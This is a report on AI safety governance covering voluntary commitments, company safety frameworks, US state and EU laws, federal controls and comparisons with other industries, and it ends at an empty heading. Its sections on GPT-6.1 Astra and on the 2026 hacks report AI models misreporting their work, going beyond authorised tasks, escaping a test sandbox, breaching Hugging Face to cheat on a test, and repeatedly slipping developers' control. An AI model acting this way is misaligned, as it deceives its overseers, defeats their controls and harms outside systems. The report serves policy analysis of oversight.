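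Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company that only kept pace with its rivals. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

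At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies included firms outside the United States, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers made a similar pledge in late 2024.

Two more agreements followed in the autumn of 2026.

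| Agreement | Companies | Main promise | Arrangement for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, with others later | A safety framework by February 2025 | Publication of the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | Each company's own outside auditor |
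| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Evaluations, warnings about risks and ways to interrupt models | Public directory of non-sensitive results |

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives both sets of reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

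The Paris Call of 9 November brought together the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, four civil society groups and ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

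Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both at the White House and in Paris. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House but not in Paris. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing.

### Why companies sign

A company risks little by signing, since none of the four agreements carries a penalty. The benefits are harder to measure. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that commitments put a company's reputation at stake and that backsliding may bring government action. A practice that spreads through voluntary promises can also become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, which exposes companies that have not adopted it to liability.

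Anthropic's chief executive says that safety practices help the company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". This is one executive's account of his own company, but it describes a benefit that only participating companies receive.

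Some companies also want to shape later rules. Anthropic said it had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* presents the White House commitments as a basis for federal rules. The threat of regulation has varied. In 2023 the Biden administration promised "decisive action" alongside the commitments, whereas Trump told reporters in September 2026 that AI companies should police themselves. Even so, IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

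### What a framework contains

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company chooses which severe risks to track, usually including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each risk it sets a threshold, a level of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. It tests new models against the thresholds, adds safeguards to any model that crosses one, and decides whether to release it.

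OpenAI's framework, for example, has two thresholds. For biological weapons, a new model counts as "High" if tests suggest it could make an existing route to a weapon easier to follow, and OpenAI must then put security controls and safeguards in place. If the model could open up an unprecedented route, it counts as "Critical", and OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Companies commonly test again after adding safeguards, often by having people try to get round them, to judge how much risk remains.

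The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, compares the frameworks of 12 developers, which differ a good deal in how they respond to the most dangerous models.

| Company | Response at the highest risk level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development until protections meet the standard |
| Meta | Stop development |
| Naver | Do not deploy |
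| Amazon | No public release without suitable safeguards |
| Microsoft | Further review and safeguards |
| Nvidia | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its own ethics committee |

The frameworks have had some effect, giving companies a reason to strengthen safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

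### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues tested whether the White House signatories had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

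The average score was 53%, or 54% in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date of 31 December 2024.

The 16 companies averaged 17% on model-weight security, and 11 of them scored zero. The body of Wang and colleagues' paper gives this figure as 22.9%, but the average cannot exceed 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.

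A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had met the indicator, so a company with excellent security but no public description of it scored zero. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and describing security in detail can help attackers. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The security score therefore measures disclosure better than it measures protection against model theft. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators in public, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

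Other parts of the rubric are generous. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling such content, and the average score for that commitment was 92.2%. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

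The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

### Publishing and rating the frameworks

Ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories (63%) are among the 12 companies in Bengio and colleagues' comparison. The other two companies, Nvidia and Magic, signed later. The six original signatories missing from the list include IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI, although the list may be incomplete.

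Wildeford reported from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all released frameworks around that time. The deadline seems to have mattered, since five companies are unlikely to have finished at about the same time without one.

Reviewers have generally criticised the frameworks' content. According to Pistillo, they complain that the frameworks are too vague, cover too few risks and are too hard for outsiders to verify. As an example of the vagueness, careful readers could disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks typically do not set numerical limits on risk, as aviation and nuclear power do, and do not fully match international standards for risk management. They consider the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

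The harshest recent assessment is Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which judges AI companies' voluntary commitments by six tests from political theory. The commitments failed on legitimacy, accountability, resilience, and whether the people affected can contest decisions. They were "strained" on the other two, correcting a system that goes wrong and making decisions at the right level of government. These are one researcher's ratings, and a scheme with no outside authority could hardly have passed a test of accountability. Rost accepts that the low ratings may reflect the system being voluntary more than anything about AI.

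### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to implement a safety framework and gives members a way to share information about risks. Neither activity involves checking whether a member follows its own framework, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits in the industry.

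The Forum's six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership directly accounts for only about three points of the gap, because information-sharing through the Forum earned members one of the 30 indicators. The six members and Inflection, which scored 36.7%, were the first companies to sign the White House commitments. The six members were large developers whose business already resembled what the commitments described, so the scores cannot separate the Forum's influence from the effect of what kind of company joins it.

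### Thresholds that companies can change

The main enforcement gap in the voluntary system is that each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed one and can rewrite the framework at any time. Companies have used that freedom since 2025.

In early 2025 Google withdrew a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. This was an ethical pledge rather than part of a safety framework, but Google could drop it as easily as a framework commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. Rost notes that no outside body could demand an explanation.

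The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy. It dropped the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

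Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This is the free-rider problem again, and a pause by one developer may indeed achieve little. But the new clause has the same weakness, because if every company adopted it, the first to release a dangerous model would free all the others to build one.

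In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with some outside review. In the critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi credits the company with announcing the change openly, and the earlier policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and influencing two state laws. But thezvi describes the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

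In February Anthropic set itself the roadmap goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, and then took it off the roadmap. This may well be real progress, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. Its *Risk Report* (2026) records that in August it had also updated two of its danger thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

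Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also given up releases that no law prohibited. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

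Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

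The decision had a commercial cost and came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that since July two OpenAI models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and that another had accessed Australia's health system database. OpenAI had already said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

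OpenAI's published framework also probably did not require the decision. The version that Bengio and colleagues summarise covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Astra's reported faults, dishonesty about its work and exceeding its instructions, do not fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI seems to have applied a broader internal standard, which outsiders could not have used to predict the decision or to object if the company had released the model.

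On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had removed the requirement to pause from its policy. The pause applies to general release, and Amodei's essay still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

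Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think voluntary steps are enough. In an essay, he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

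## Laws and government measures on AI safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union imposes similar duties and lets companies sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary agreements, although in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

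### The bill that failed and the one that passed

California's first attempt at an AI safety law was stricter than its current one. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits, build a way to shut down their models and face clearer liability for harm. The legislature passed it, but several large developers strongly opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

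Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes the group's June 2025 report, which drew much of its evidence from the companies. Anthropic had said its Claude 4 models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons, and OpenAI's o3 had reportedly outperformed 94% of virologists on one test. The companies' voluntary testing under their frameworks thus helped make the case for a law.

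Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the report. He said in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that it would codify the developers' voluntary agreements and create a level playing field. The legislature gave the same reason in the law, according to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. The offshore regulator had used a similar argument in 2010, when it pointed to operators without a programme.

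California lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups opposed it and three more wanted further changes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

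### What the three state laws require

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold at the time, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

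| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Large developers must publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus the results of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
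| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York deadline and penalties are those Hochul announced when she signed the Act. She also announced a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

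In California and Illinois, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. Neither law sets the thresholds or specifies how strong the safeguards must be. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

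Some duties cover models that a company does not release. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries. This duty matters more when companies hold back their most capable models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

Illinois also requires registration. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the statement covers matters such as the company's offices and owners, so filing it involves no judgement about whether a model is safe.

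### Breaking a promise that the company wrote

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which turns the company's own promises into legal obligations. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the early 1980s, lawyers for Canadian chemical companies feared that a judge might hold their clients to the industry's one-page safety statement. SB 53 gives a judge the power to hold an AI company to its framework.

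Suppose one company promises in its framework to have outside tests for biological weapons risks before every release, while a rival promises such tests "where appropriate". If both release a model without the tests, the attorney general has a strong case against the first and a weak one against the second, even if the second's model is more dangerous. A company worried about penalties therefore has a reason to promise less.

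Publishing frameworks gives companies a reason to keep them strong, because customers, journalists and future employees can compare them. SB 53 also requires a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the state cannot reject the change or the justification. The state can penalise a developer for breaking a commitment, but the developer can avoid this by withdrawing the commitment first. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and nothing in the law obliged the company to keep it.

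The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban may be easier to enforce than a vague promise, since investigators can compare a public statement with internal records.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A single failure might involve several violations, but the damage to a company's reputation would probably cost it more than the fines.

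A bigger weakness is that violations of the now-binding promises may go undetected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, assess the developer's internal controls and report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

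Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. However, the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, but does not assess whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. A company that faithfully followed a weak policy could therefore receive a clean report.

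The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on company premises. The state receives the redacted report, but the audit section gives it no power to choose the auditor or order a second audit. Either power would make it harder for a company to favour lenient auditors.

It's not entirely clear when Illinois's duty to report incidents begins. National Law Review (2026) gives January 2028, but the Act sets no separate date for this duty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law as a whole takes effect in January 2027.

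### Why companies backed the laws

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and the state's House passed it unanimously. On the day of that vote, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. The company said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework".

The laws require relatively little new work from these companies, which already had frameworks, and oblige their competitors to publish one too. Developers also prefer a few similar laws to many different ones. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a company that complies with all three has little reason to run a separate, weaker system elsewhere.

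Low cost does not fully explain the companies' support, because OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, which included the yearly audits that California had dropped. In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a reversal by a company that had opposed the bill in 2024, but SB 53 dates from 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) describes a change of emphasis instead, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to fit federal and international ones and did not name SB 53.

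No single disaster prompted the three state AI laws, whereas Congress ordered the chemical safety rules after Bhopal and the Phillips explosion, and the airline rule after the Colgan Air crash. All three governors signed their laws before 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a sponsor of the Illinois law, said the aim was to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

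Lawmakers had warnings from experts, worrying test results from the companies, and frameworks they could copy into law. The lack of federal legislation also left room for states to act, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. It is hard to say which of these factors mattered most, but the failure of SB 1047 suggests that company opposition could still defeat a stricter bill in 2024.

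### The European code of practice

Binding duties came first in the EU, where the AI Act has applied them to developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so the Act covers more models.

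Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. The European Commission published the first code for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign, but they must meet the duties either way. A developer that signs can cite the code as evidence of compliance, while one that refuses must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. US nuclear plants have a similar choice over training, where INPO accreditation is optional but counts as compliance with the federal rule.

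Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the requirements of the EU AI Act, whereas a chemical firm could avoid the work of Responsible Care by not joining.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

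The code could also influence American law. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contained a clause that would treat a developer as having met part of its duties if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

### Voluntary testing and export controls in Washington

A June 2026 executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. It set no computing threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

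On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

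The argument depends on what a company expects to happen if it doesn't take part. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is costly, so a developer that believes the government may order this has a strong reason to submit the model first and wait for approval. This threat is immediate, whereas offshore operators in the 1990s faced only the distant prospect of a rule. But no law requires a developer to obtain approval, and Anthropic's models were back in less than three weeks. Two interventions are also little evidence of a settled system.

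If the administration's testing framework is a licensing system, it lacks features that would let outsiders judge it, such as published criteria. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The state laws, by contrast, require companies to publish a great deal about their methods but give officials no power to stop a model's release.

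President Trump has otherwise preferred promises, such as the White House accord that six companies signed in September. Tam notes in *United States*, a November 2026 summary of the field, that several bipartisan bills in Congress would go further but none has become law.

### Preemption and the bills in Congress

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The White House and many technology companies that dislike rules that vary by state have sought it since 2025. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, supporters tried again through the annual defence bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose it (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). An executive order against state AI laws has not displaced the state framework laws, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers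 Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would preempt some state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard with risk-management frameworks, independent audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Another bipartisan bill introduced the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm.

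Federal preemption no longer necessarily means weaker rules. A federal law with yearly audits would add to what California requires now, but one that preempted state laws without requiring audits would undo the main advance in Illinois, its audit requirement.

The states have prepared for a federal standard. California can let developers meet its incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

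### Hacks that fell outside the reporting rules

In the summer of 2026, an incident tested SB 53 in a way its drafters had not planned for. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in a server that was supposed to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack.

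Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the breach, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
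- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been hurt, and only if several conditions are met. By narrowing the definition in 2025, lawmakers excluded the near misses that airlines and nuclear plants learn from most. Illinois copied the definition, so its shorter deadline would not have helped here.

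California sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta accused it of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by a state over the attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

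Bonta's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models. If the court accepts this claim, a company could be liable for a misleading safety promise even in a state without a framework law. OSHA similarly relied on the general duty clause before it had a process safety standard. Such a case takes far longer than an inspection, and the court must first decide whether existing laws apply to a new kind of harm.

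Other states have begun investigations. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena. Bonta told a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

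In 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It will be hard to judge how well it works, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first yearly summary, due by 1 January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It argues that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, better reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author who now works for Anthropic, helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, so the report is partly an assessment by the law's designers.

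*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, for much the same reason.

Newsom ordered a review in September, after the hacks and after a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and revives parts of the bill he had vetoed. It recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, its proposals would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, widen the range of incidents covered, and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.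 They would also allow limits on the use of AI to design AI.

Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors, rather than companies choosing their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Illinois's rules on fees and financial interests would not remove that pressure, because a developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

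The most far-reaching proposal is an emergency shutdown power. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. This would give California some of the power that the federal government used against Anthropic in June, but with published conditions and a right to judicial review.

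These recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Newsom has signed two related bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other setting up a register of AI auditors. He told state agencies to speed up work on both. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

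## Whether these industries are good models for AI

California and New York based their AI laws on companies' own frameworks, much as the offshore regulator adopted the oil industry's standard. Many people designing oversight for AI also look to older industries as models. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry and turn them into seven recommendations, five for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. They think voluntary initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise to new risks without burdening the companies excessively.

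The choice of industries favours this conclusion, because both have successful consortia. They can show how a good programme works, but not how often programmes succeed. Von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code*, studied the chemical industry to inform AI standards and found only mixed evidence that the industry's programme had made plants safer.

Von Knebel also found that a voluntary programme can matter, even if its direct effect is small, by supplying ideas for later regulation. After the attacks of September 2001, the US chemical association added a security code that sorted sites into four risk tiers and called for owners to assess the sites' vulnerabilities. The federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants later included both ideas. Wildeford makes a similar point about airlines, whose voluntary practices later became the basis of FAA rules.

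### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most of its themes concern the atomic bomb's early history, rivalry between states and international agreements. A newer group of studies covers domestic safety regulation, including the regulation of power plants.

Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, progress is faster, and governments disagree about the risks. Several of these objections target proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the main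 governments agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that training a model takes costly equipment and a lot of energy. The point about equipment and energy applies to training but not to a finished model, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them.

An AI equivalent of INPO would avoid some of these problems, because INPO visits companies that have agreed to let it in and looks at how they run their plants, so it does not have to hunt for hidden material. The objections about competition, speed and disagreement over risk would still apply.

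Hatz argues that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it can supply concepts, help regulators avoid policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a regulator who learns mainly what to avoid still has to work out what to build.

### Proposals for an AI oversight body

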